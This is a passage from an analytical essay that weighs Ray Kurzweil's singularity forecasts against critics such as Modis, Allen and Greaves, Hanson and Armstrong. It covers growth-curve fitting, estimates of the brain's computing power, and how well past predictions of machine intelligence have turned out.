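Kurzweil answered, correctly, that smooth growth can still pass a point where technology transforms the world. Water, for example, heats smoothly and then boils. But predicting when it will boil requires knowing its boiling point as well as its temperature curve. Kurzweil sets the point of transformation by comparing computers with brains, so his predicted date depends on that comparison, however smooth the curve is.

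### What a good fit can prove

To show how well his exponential curves matched the data, Kurzweil printed a statistic called R² beside them, with values near 1. Modis objected that a steep line and a nearly flat one have a correlation of exactly 1, although either would describe the other terribly. His example works only when R² is calculated as a correlation, because an R² based on the distance between the data and the fitted curve would show the mismatch. Even so, R² is high for almost anything that keeps rising. Kurzweil's exponential for American economic output had an R² close to 1, but Modis also compared the distances directly using chi-square, a measure on which a lower score means a better fit, and the exponential scored 3,250 while a levelling curve scored 1,112.

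That levelling curve was a logistic, which Modis regards as the law of all natural growth:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. The growth rate is proportional both to the current level and to the distance left to the ceiling. The standard example is rabbits in a fenced field, which multiply freely at first and then run short of grass.

Long before the midpoint, the logistic is almost identical to the exponential M·e^(α(t − t₀)). The ratio of the logistic to the exponential is exactly 1 − X/M, so when the logistic has reached 10% of its ceiling, for example, it is 10% below the exponential.

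| Share of the ceiling reached | Distance below the matching exponential | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 100 times |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 times |
| 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 2 times |

A gap of 10 per cent between an exponential curve and one that levels off is about 0.05 powers of ten. That is too small to see on a chart like Nordhaus's, which covers sixteen powers of ten, and errors in old computer prices are much larger. But the ceiling could be close. A quantity that has been growing by half each year and stands at 10 per cent of its ceiling reaches half its ceiling about five and a half years later, and by then its growth rate has roughly halved.

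This ambiguity is also a problem for Modis, because early data that can't rule out a ceiling can't show how high it would be. When Modis fitted a curve to world population in the twentieth century, he got a ceiling of about 9 billion people. When he used population since the time of Christ, he got 1.75 trillion. He allowed for an error of up to 75 per cent in the second figure, but the two ceilings differ by a factor of nearly 200.

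Extrapolating exponential growth backwards is no safer than extrapolating it forwards. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plotted the complexity of genomes on a logarithmic scale and found a straight line that doubled every 376 million years. Extended back to a single unit of DNA, the line puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, but the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old. They concluded that life began elsewhere in the universe. A simpler explanation is that genomes grew faster at first, so the straight line doesn't hold that far back.

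### Modis's own forecasts

Modis tried to locate the ceilings anyway, with mixed results. His best case is AIDS in the United States. A logistic curve fitted to data up to 1988 levelled off with the disease causing 2.3 per cent of all deaths. Many people expected far worse, but the next decade's data matched the curve.

Modis's technology forecasts did badly. In 2012 he argued that the number of transistors on a chip would rise less than eightfold before Moore's law ended. Nvidia's largest chip had 7.1 billion transistors that year and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise. He also expected internet use to stop growing at 72 per cent of Americans and, for the time being, at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 68 per cent of the whole world was online in 2024. Modis had allowed for a second wave of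 internet growth, but only after a decade-long lull, which did not occur.

The milestones gave him a more direct test against Kurzweil. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the canonical milestones are equally important, so the change C brought by each one is

C = I / T

where I is the shared importance and T the number of years to the next milestone. Shorter gaps mean more change. An exponential fitted to these values predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The logistic version predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, observed that none of the five had appeared.

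Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023. The exponential forecast was therefore badly wrong, while the logistic curve, which had predicted a gap of 38 years, put the milestone ten years too late. He refitted the curve to a shorter list of milestones, all from human history, and now expects the next one around 2050, with less change than AI brought. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats that date and suggests that society's complexity is near its peak.

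The evidence for a peak is thin. In Modis's latest list, the gaps between milestones since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The last gap is shorter than the two equal ones before it, which on their own would look like a slowdown. Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and he acknowledges that the last six largely determine his forecasts. ChatGPT produced one of the four main lists behind the new fit, though Modis checked and edited it.

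He also offers the analogy of mixing cream into coffee. The two are simple to describe before and after mixing but complicated in between, so complexity rises and then falls. But a cup of coffee is a closed system, whereas the Earth receives energy from the sun. Even if the analogy holds, it is no reason to put the peak in this century.

### Can one S-curve follow another?

Kurzweil's defence is the chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, replied that such chains have slow periods between curves and that the chain as a whole eventually levels off. Kurzweil himself said in his reply to Kelly that anyone extending an exponential has to make sure that the technologies needed to continue it are available and won't saturate.

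Suppose an old technology's improvement in price-performance has slowed to 10 per cent a year, while its successor's price-performance doubles every year but starts out a hundred times worse. The successor needs nearly eight years to catch up. Unless its development began years before the old technology slowed, buyers get only 10 per cent improvement a year in the meantime. Someone also has to pay for the successor while its price-performance is worse, perhaps because it has another advantage, such as size or reliability.

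The successor must also have plenty of room to improve. To keep price-performance rising by half each year, a technology that leads for twenty years must improve about 3,300-fold, and one that leads for forty years about 11 million-fold. The law of accelerating returns requires even more improvement, because it holds that the growth rate itself rises.

Computing has met these conditions four times, which is Kurzweil's best evidence. But each success depended on particular properties of relays, tubes or silicon, which don't guarantee a fifth success.

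American oil production, one of Modis's favourite examples of a logistic curve, peaked in 1970 and had fallen by nearly half by 2008. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, and production passed the old peak in 2018. As Kurzweil would expect, a new technology raised production past its apparent limit, but this took almost half a century. A similar delay in computing would make a singularity forecast for 2045 wrong.

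### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the idea of chained S-curves to AI. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems for each year from 1950 to 2023. In their fit, the third wave, deep learning, reaches its midpoint in 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040, by which time there would be about twice as many systems as in 2023. Counts of AI preprints from 2008 to 2023 also gave a midpoint in 2024. Jin and colleagues concluded that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future, although they expect another breakthrough before the third wave ends.

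Their curve fits very closely, with an R² of 0.9996. Even the simple exponential that they reject has an R² of 0.945, which illustrates Modis's complaint about that statistic. But any sum of logistic curves levels off, so the levelling comes from the choice of formula. The midpoint of the third wave also lies beyond the last data point.

Another formula, which researchers devised for financial bubbles, has growth speeding up towards a critical date. It did almost as well as the three waves on a score that penalises extra parameters, with 168.9 against 168.6, where lower is better. Its average percentage error was worse, at 15 per cent against 3. Still, because a formula for runaway growth scored so close, the data are only weak evidence on whether a ceiling exists.

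The midpoints of the fitted curves, when growth is fastest, are also inconsistent. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves for three groups of systems and got midpoints of 2017 for those from universities, 2022 for those from industry and 2021 for collaborations between the two. If these groups make up the total, its growth must have peaked by 2022, yet the curve for the total has a midpoint in 2024.

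The study forecasts how many notable systems researchers will build. Even if its curve fit the data perfectly, the forecast would have little bearing on what those systems will be able to do. A weak chatbot and a far more capable successor each add one to the count. Capability could rise faster than ever while companies released fewer models a year, or stall while they published thousands of papers.

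### Progress outside computing

Computing might also be a poor guide to technology in general. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked that Kurzweil sees exponentials everywhere, from economic output to brain imaging, mobile phones and the cost of DNA sequencing. Some of these trends really are exponential. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later, a faster fall than under Moore's law.

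Such gains may not change people's lives. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) pointed out that chips that measure many substances in a single drop of blood don't bring better diagnosis without advances in biology and pathology, and that doctors already have more data than they can use. He was less convincing about brain implants. He mocked the idea that people would send thoughts to a computer as fast as speech by 2020, when the record was about five letters a minute at the time he wrote. That date was too early, but in 2023 Stanford researchers decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

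Nordmann also criticized a popular chart of productivity over human history, which is almost flat until 1750 and then nearly vertical. He attributed the rise to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, and denied that it measures technological progress. His denial goes too far, since economists credit technology with much of the growth in output per person. But he is right that a chart of output can't separate the effects of capitalism from those of technology.

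He offered his grandmother's life as a counterexample to acceleration. She was born in the 1880s and lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and an 80 per cent fall in child mortality. He thought his own lifetime had brought less change. Readers responded with long lists of inventions since the 1950s, so the debate had the same problem as Kurzweil's milestones, because each side chose which events to count.

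In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, took more than 7,000 innovations from a published chronology and divided the number in each period by world population. Innovations per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. American patents per person peaked around 1915.

Critics objected that the counts give a minor gadget the same weight as the transistor, and that the editors of a chronology may not yet recognise which recent inventions matter. The futurist John Smart argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where compilers of such lists don't see it. Dividing by population is also questionable, because everyone can use an invention, whoever made it. The world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per head could fall by half while the yearly total doubled. Huebner's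 figures do suggest that each innovation takes more people than it used to, but they are weak evidence that technology as a whole is slowing.

Measured rates of improvement avoid the problem of choosing events. Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, collected some in a 2015 essay. *Moore's Curse* argues that the success of microchips has given people false expectations about other fields. The last row of the table repeats the computing trend from the previous section for comparison.

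| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| American maize yields since 1950 | 2 per cent | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbines, twentieth century | 1.5 per cent | 47 years |
| Light per watt from indoor lamps, 1881–2014 | 2.6 per cent | 27 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel, 1900–1958 | 5.6 per cent | 13 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel since 1958 | about zero | none |
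| Computation per dollar | about 50 per cent | under 2 years |

Travel is the best example of a chain of S-curves that ended. Jets replaced ocean liners and were 25 times as fast, but the supersonic Concorde never became cheap enough to replace ordinary jets. Smil's comparison is a little unfair to the slower technologies, because a turbine can't convert more than 100% of its heat into electricity, while chips started very far from any physical limit. Kurzweil would add that his law applies mainly to information technology and that other fields speed up as they become digital, as genetics did. That may happen, but food, steel and transport still require moving and transforming a lot of matter, and cheaper computing helps with only part of that.

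Even in computing, steady progress has required more and more research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of chip density by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number from research spending, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. Density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, but doubling it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, and it also declined in farming and medicine.

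These results bear directly on Kurzweil's 2001 model, which has no term for discoveries becoming harder. The industry kept Moore's law going by doubling its research effort roughly every ten years, although the exponential looked self-sustaining. If effort had stayed level while research productivity fell at the same rate, the growth rate of chip density would have halved each decade. Kurzweil could reply that a growing industry can afford more researchers, as it has so far. If productivity keeps falling at that rate, continuing the trend for another forty years would take about sixteen times today's research effort, from people or from machines that can do their work.

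## Arguments that hardware does not supply intelligence

However cheap computation becomes, a machine needs software to make it intelligent. Kurzweil agreed, saying in Edge's *The Singularity* that without such software a machine as fast as the brain would be just "an extremely fast calculator". His critics emphasized this in the 2000s and early 2010s, before large language models existed, so their arguments can now be compared with what has happened since.

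### Estimating the brain's computing power

Comparing computers with brains requires a figure for the brain, and researchers often get one by counting signals. Neurons pass signals to each other across connections called synapses, so:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by multiplying the number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵), the average number of signals per second at each (0.1 to 1), and the number of operations needed to reproduce what one signal does (1 to 100). The result ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Kurzweil also multiplied the number of connections by a rate for each, but he allowed 200 calculations per second per connection, far more than the average number of signals, so his estimate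 is near the top of Carlsmith's range.

The roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do similar work. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second, and that a computer needs 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Scaling up by neurons gives 10¹², because the brain has only about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain works much as the retina does.

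In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford estimated how much computation a brain simulation would need at different levels of detail. The table lists their figures alongside the others, with the price of hardware that could supply that much computation, based on 2026 prices for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Hardware cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | $2,000 |
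| Carlsmith, from synaptic signals | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | $200 to $2 million |
| Kurzweil, enough to do what a brain does | 10¹⁶ | $200,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, neurons as simple signalling units | 10¹⁸ | $20 million |
| Kurzweil, every nonlinear detail inside neurons | 10¹⁹ | $200 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | $200 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, the brain's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | $200 trillion |

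Published estimates of the brain's computing power collected by AI Impacts range from 10¹² to 10²⁸, a span of sixteen powers of ten. If computation per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 each year, each power of ten takes 5.7 years, so the choice of estimate can move the date when affordable hardware matches a brain by about ninety years. At that rate, Kurzweil's own two estimates give dates seventeen years apart.

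Most of the disagreement is about which details matter for thinking. In 2021, researchers in Jerusalem needed an artificial neural network of five to eight layers to reproduce the responses of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, which suggests that a few operations per signal may be far too few. But much of what a neuron does may make no difference to what the whole brain can do. Nobody can say which details matter without knowing more about how the brain works, so even estimating how much computing power is needed depends on neuroscience.

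### Why speed says nothing about the program

Operations per second measure how fast a computer does arithmetic, whatever the arithmetic is for. A computer stuck in an endless loop can perform as many operations per second as one forecasting the weather.

Sorting a list shows how much the program matters. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons. Sorting small groups and then merging them takes about 2 × 10⁷, so a computer 25,000 times slower can finish in the same time. Faster hardware can make up for the poorer method because that method does eventually work. But in 2005 nobody had a program that would have produced the general intelligence Kurzweil had in mind, however fast the computer.

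The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He added that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it will happen, and gave jet-pack commuting and domed cities as examples of imagined futures that had not. It is fair to ask for evidence, but his argument gives no reason to think that the software needed for machine intelligence won't be developed.

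The philosopher John Searle had gone further in a review of an earlier Kurzweil book for The New York Review of Books, arguing that a program only manipulates symbols, so running it faster cannot make it understand anything. Even if he is right, the forecast of disruption depends on what machines can do, and a chess computer can win whether or not it understands chess.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in 2000 that large programs were becoming slower and more fragile even as computers improved, so software showed nothing like Moore's law. Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* with an example from speech recognition, his own field. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours of training and required users to pause between words. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and handled continuous speech. This refutes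 the idea that all software stagnates, but the newer program also ran on a far faster computer, so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from software. Lanier's lasting point is that software progresses at its own rate, which forecasters have to measure before predicting when machine intelligence will arrive.

In *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, rejected Kurzweil's case for the arrival of machine intelligence. McDermott believed machine intelligence was possible and had written a book defending the view that minds are computational. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, disputed the part of McDermott's criticism that concerned self-improving machines. Goertzel thought Kurzweil had described one plausible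 scenario well, in which human-level AI first comes from emulating the brain, but he didn't think it was the only one.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves turned these doubts into a full argument against the 2045 date in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks it into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as hardware, because running today's programs faster doesn't make them smarter.
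2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience, which is unlikely.
4. Copying a brain requires a good account of how its parts behave, which neuroscientists mostly lack.
5. Building from scratch is also unlikely to work by 2045, because AI research is far from the goal and isn't improving exponentially.

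Allen and Greaves explained the slow progress with what they called the complexity brake. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need ever more specialized knowledge and have to keep expanding their theories. Their main example was the brain. In an extract in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that neuroscientists find more variation between neurons the closer they look. They also argued that breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule, since an unexpected discovery can make researchers across a field reconsider what they thought was settled.

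To illustrate the brake with numbers, suppose each deeper level of explanation takes twice as much research as the one before, and the yearly amount of research doubles every ten years. The field then advances about one level a decade, so understanding grows linearly even though research effort grows exponentially.

Neuroscience is a loose parallel. *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that membership of the Society for Neuroscience rose from 500 in 1970 to almost 40,000. Membership therefore doubled about every six years, and few people would claim that understanding of the brain also grew eightyfold. The comparison is limited because understanding has no agreed unit, and membership also grows when a society becomes more popular.

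The lack of a unit is also a problem for Allen and Greaves. Slow progress rules out success by 2045 only if the remaining distance is large, and they estimated neither the distance nor the speed. AI Impacts made this criticism and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen and Greaves. Kurzweil's forecast also lacks these estimates.

Allen and Greaves's observation about the third route, building from scratch, looks better now than their conclusion. They noted that children first acquire general knowledge of the world and then add special skills. AI researchers had mostly done the reverse, building narrow expert systems and hoping to combine them into something general. The resulting systems failed outside the area their designers had in mind.

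### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered within days. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited none of Kurzweil's work except the 2001 essay. The longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) contain his substantive arguments.

Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil replied by comparing it with thermodynamics, in which a gas behaves predictably even though each of its particles moves unpredictably. The comparison is weak because the gas laws hold under known conditions, and physicists know what changes when those conditions change. Technology projects also share suppliers, investors and ideas, so many of them can fail together.

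Kurzweil also argued from the size of the genome. Allen and Greaves had stressed how individually the brain's circuits are formed, and Kurzweil replied that if every circuit had its own design, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. His arithmetic is right. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 binary digits, so a list of where 10¹⁴ connections lead would fill some 460 trillion bytes. The genome holds about 800 million, nearly 600,000 times fewer, so the genes can't contain a wiring list. In Edge, Kurzweil had already proposed that they specify processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organize themselves as a person interacts with the world. He estimated that the cortex contains around a billion repeated pattern-recognizing mechanisms.

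The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this reasoning a year earlier in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argued that when a small seed of information starts a process that keeps taking in more, the size of the seed doesn't limit how complex the result can be. For instance, you can't work out how much information went into Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel processor.

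Myers is right about the adult brain, but Kurzweil was describing only its initial design. Kurzweil's argument is weak for a different reason: genes work only inside a cell that reads them and builds proteins, so an engineer who wanted to grow a brain from the genome would have to reproduce that machinery too. A short design can also be very hard to find. Kurzweil allowed about fifty million bytes for the compressed genome, or 400 million binary digits, and an engineer who knew only that length would still have to work out what the program should contain.

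Kurzweil's remaining argument was that data about the brain was doubling every year. He also cited this growth against a reviewer in Commentary who saw no vast increase in understanding. But data can pile up without becoming useful. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which some experts thought had temporarily slowed drug development by overwhelming companies with information.

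Complete wiring diagrams give a rough check on the pace of brain mapping. Biologists published one for a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000, in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled every 4.3 years on average. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which would take nineteen more doublings, so at this pace its diagram would arrive after 2100. If the number doubled yearly, as Kurzweil expected, the diagram would arrive in about 2043. The estimate of after 2100 may be far too pessimistic, because it relies on only two diagrams and most of the growth came in the 2020s. Still, biologists have had the worm's diagram for forty years and cannot yet use it to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour.

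Big Think reports that Kurzweil later attributed Allen's doubts to "scientist's pessimism", meaning that researchers absorbed in the next generation of a technology can't take a description of the tenth generation seriously. He may be right about the psychology, but an inventor's optimism is just as easy to explain, and neither explanation is evidence of how hard the problem is.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

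Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the fourth step. He expects engineers eventually to scan a brain and run a working copy of it, which he calls an em, short for emulation. Allen and Greaves had compared this with simulating a bird, which requires knowing how the parts work together as well as having a complete anatomical diagram. Hanson agreed that people built aeroplanes from general principles of flight because they couldn't simulate a bird in detail. But he argued that a detailed enough simulation would also fly, so the history of aeroplanes doesn't show that anyone has to understand a brain in the abstract before copying it.

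He had defended the idea more fully against the technology writer Timothy Lee earlier that year. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, argued that one computer can imitate another exactly only because people designed both, with a specification that defines which details matter. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out. Lee expected small errors to grow until the simulation failed, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

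Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that the weather is a bad comparison, because evolution shaped the brain to process signals. A device that turns inputs into useful outputs has to keep those signals separate from everything else inside it, or random disturbances would ruin the result. A copy of the brain therefore needs only a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He pointed out that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with signalling between neurons. He also cited 200,000 people with artificial ears, which replace the signals of the natural ear without copying its tissue.

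The drug example is good evidence that a copy needn't be perfect. The artificial ears are weaker evidence, because they replace a fairly simple sensor and the wearer's brain learns to interpret the new signals. A copied brain would also have to learn, so its cell models must include how connections change over months and years, which is harder to measure than how a neuron responds to a pulse. Even if Hanson is right, cheap computation provides neither the scan nor the cell models, so his answer does not support the 2045 date.

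The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman raised a related objection. He told IEEE Spectrum that every brain is unique and changes with each experience, and that the same stimulus never produces exactly the same set of signals twice. He called the singularity "a very unlikely idea". This variation would make it seriously difficult to preserve a particular person in a machine, but it favors the possibility of general intelligence in machines. Billions of differently wired brains can all speak and reason, so the exact wiring can't be essential to either.

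### What happened to the argument

The decisive evidence came from the third route, which Allen and Greaves thought unlikely to succeed in time. In 2012, a year after their essay, a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers used methods that dated largely from the 1980s and trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Their success depended on far more data and computation than researchers had in that decade.

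Language models use the same approach on a larger scale. The network begins with random numeric settings and predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. A training program then calculates how to change each setting to improve the prediction slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. People write the training program, which is short, and the computation finds the billions of settings that determine what the finished model does. Models trained this way translate, write working computer programs and answer questions in most academic subjects, and their measured abilities kept rising through 2025 and 2026.

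The premise that failed is therefore Allen and Greaves's claim that advanced software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Nobody had that understanding when language models acquired broad abilities, and nobody has it now. The complexity brake did not stop progress either, because it limits how fast people can explain a system, and training doesn't require an explanation. Kurzweil's letter to Commentary described an early example, a team whose translation software he rated about as good as professional translators, although no one on the team spoke Arabic.

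Later progress also weakened Lee's example. To show that knowing a system's parts may not be enough to predict the whole, he chose protein folding, which experts believed to be computationally intractable in general. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a network trained on known protein structures, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. The general problem may still be intractable, but biologists needed answers only for proteins that occur in nature.

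Artificial neural networks borrow a few ideas from biology, but this does not support Kurzweil's plan to get the software from brain scans. Kurzweil himself told Allen that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain performs similar functions, which undermined both his opponents' premise and his own plan. His genome argument has held up better, at least as an analogy, because language models also combine a compact initial design with a very large amount of learning.

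The success of training also makes the second link stronger than the critics allowed. Pinker and Lanier assumed that people have to write software, so faster machines would leave the hard part undone. But when a machine finds its own program by training, extra computation also supplies some of the software. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a 2021 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents the case for going further and treating a network's size and training time as the key variables. On this view, human-level AI becomes possible in principle once engineers can train a network as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime. The largest network at the time was about a thousandth of that size.

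Comparing GPT-4 with a human brain tests the idea that a machine matching the brain's computation will match its abilities. At Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in its first twenty years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly three times as many, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person, yet it failed at simple planning puzzles and couldn't do most jobs unaided. Training computation was growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would cover the four powers of ten in Carlsmith's range in less than seven years. This supports Kurzweil's defence that fast growth makes errors in the brain estimate less important. But the comparison can't be used to predict what a machine will be able to do when it passes that estimate.

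People and AI models also differ greatly in software. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, more than 100,000 times as many. People evidently learn language by a method that AI researchers haven't found, and counting operations per second would not reveal it. Developers have compensated by using more data and computation, which works as long as they can get both.

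Allen and Greaves's original objection still applies to the part of the 2045 forecast in which people merge with machines. Engineers can train a language model without knowing how the cortex represents a thought, but a device that adds to someone's thoughts would have to exchange signals with the cortex in a form it can use.

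## The record of forecasts made from computing power

Forecasters have used hardware trends to predict when machine intelligence will arrive since the 1970s, and some of the predicted dates have now passed. One of the first was Hans Moravec, the roboticist who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his dates changed over thirty years. While researching computer vision in the early 1970s, he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to interpret stereo images in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it needed faster machines and tried to work out how much faster. The last forecast in the table comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998).

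| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | Kind of machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked chips, paid for by a project on the scale of Apollo | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer | the 2020s |

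Moravec's expected date moved back by about forty years, mostly because he changed his view of how much anyone would spend. His first and last forecasts fit the same price trend. In 1974 he calculated that transistors were getting a hundred times cheaper every decade. At that pace, raising his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold adds ten years, and waiting until the machine costs $1,000 instead of a few billion dollars adds a little over thirty.

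Moravec's hardware forecast has done well on processing power. At 2026 prices, 10¹⁴ operations per second cost about $2,000 in 16-bit arithmetic and $500 in 4-bit. He was also right to disregard the engineers who announced the end of progress in chips, first in the mid-1970s and again in 1996, although the quantum devices he expected to replace ordinary transistors have not done so. His forecast has done less well on memory. He thought a humanlike machine would need 100 million megabytes, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections. A $40,000 AI chip has roughly 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so the machine would need about 500 chips, at a cost of about $20 million.

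Moravec also claimed that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. In robot vision, a million instructions per second had been enough to follow a white line, and 100 million to follow a road. He checked his estimate of the whole brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But he had no measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

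Moravec based his forecast on when hardware would become cheap, which gave a date that was too early for humanlike robots and too late for machines that write. No robot in 2026 has an ordinary adult's range of physical skills, however expensive its computer, while language models write and program well. Moravec had assumed that nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person, because human labor is cheap. Yet in the same paper he described how such spending could be worthwhile, with a large computer training a program once and every customer getting a copy. AI companies now spend far more than $20 million on training a single model because millions of people can use it.

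### Kurzweil's score, by Kurzweil and by others

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He treated the first two groups as successes. Earlier that year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he had found only 108 predictions for 2009 in the book and had given himself an even better score.

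Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at Oxford, recruited volunteers to assess Ray Kurzweil's predictions more independently. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine people rated 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They made 531 ratings, nearly a third of them by one volunteer who rated every statement. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. They rated only 12 per cent true, another 12 per cent weakly true and 52 per cent plainly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

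In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of several well-known futurists using a stricter standard. Working from Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, he rated 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 if a few doubtful items were included.

| Judge | Predictions | Scale | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | five categories | 94 per cent |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | four categories | 86 per cent |
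| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | five points | 42 per cent (27 true, 15 weakly true) |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | five points | 30 per cent |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | five points | 24 per cent (12 true, 12 weakly true) |
| Luu | 59 for various years | correct as written, or not | 7 per cent |

Kurzweil and Armstrong's nine volunteers scored his predictions differently mostly because they disagreed about what his sentences meant. Allowances for lateness explain little of the gap. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category, for things he expected within a few years, adds only 8 percentage points to his score, and the volunteers also accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Without that category, his score is still 78 per cent, almost three times the volunteers' share of plain "true" ratings.

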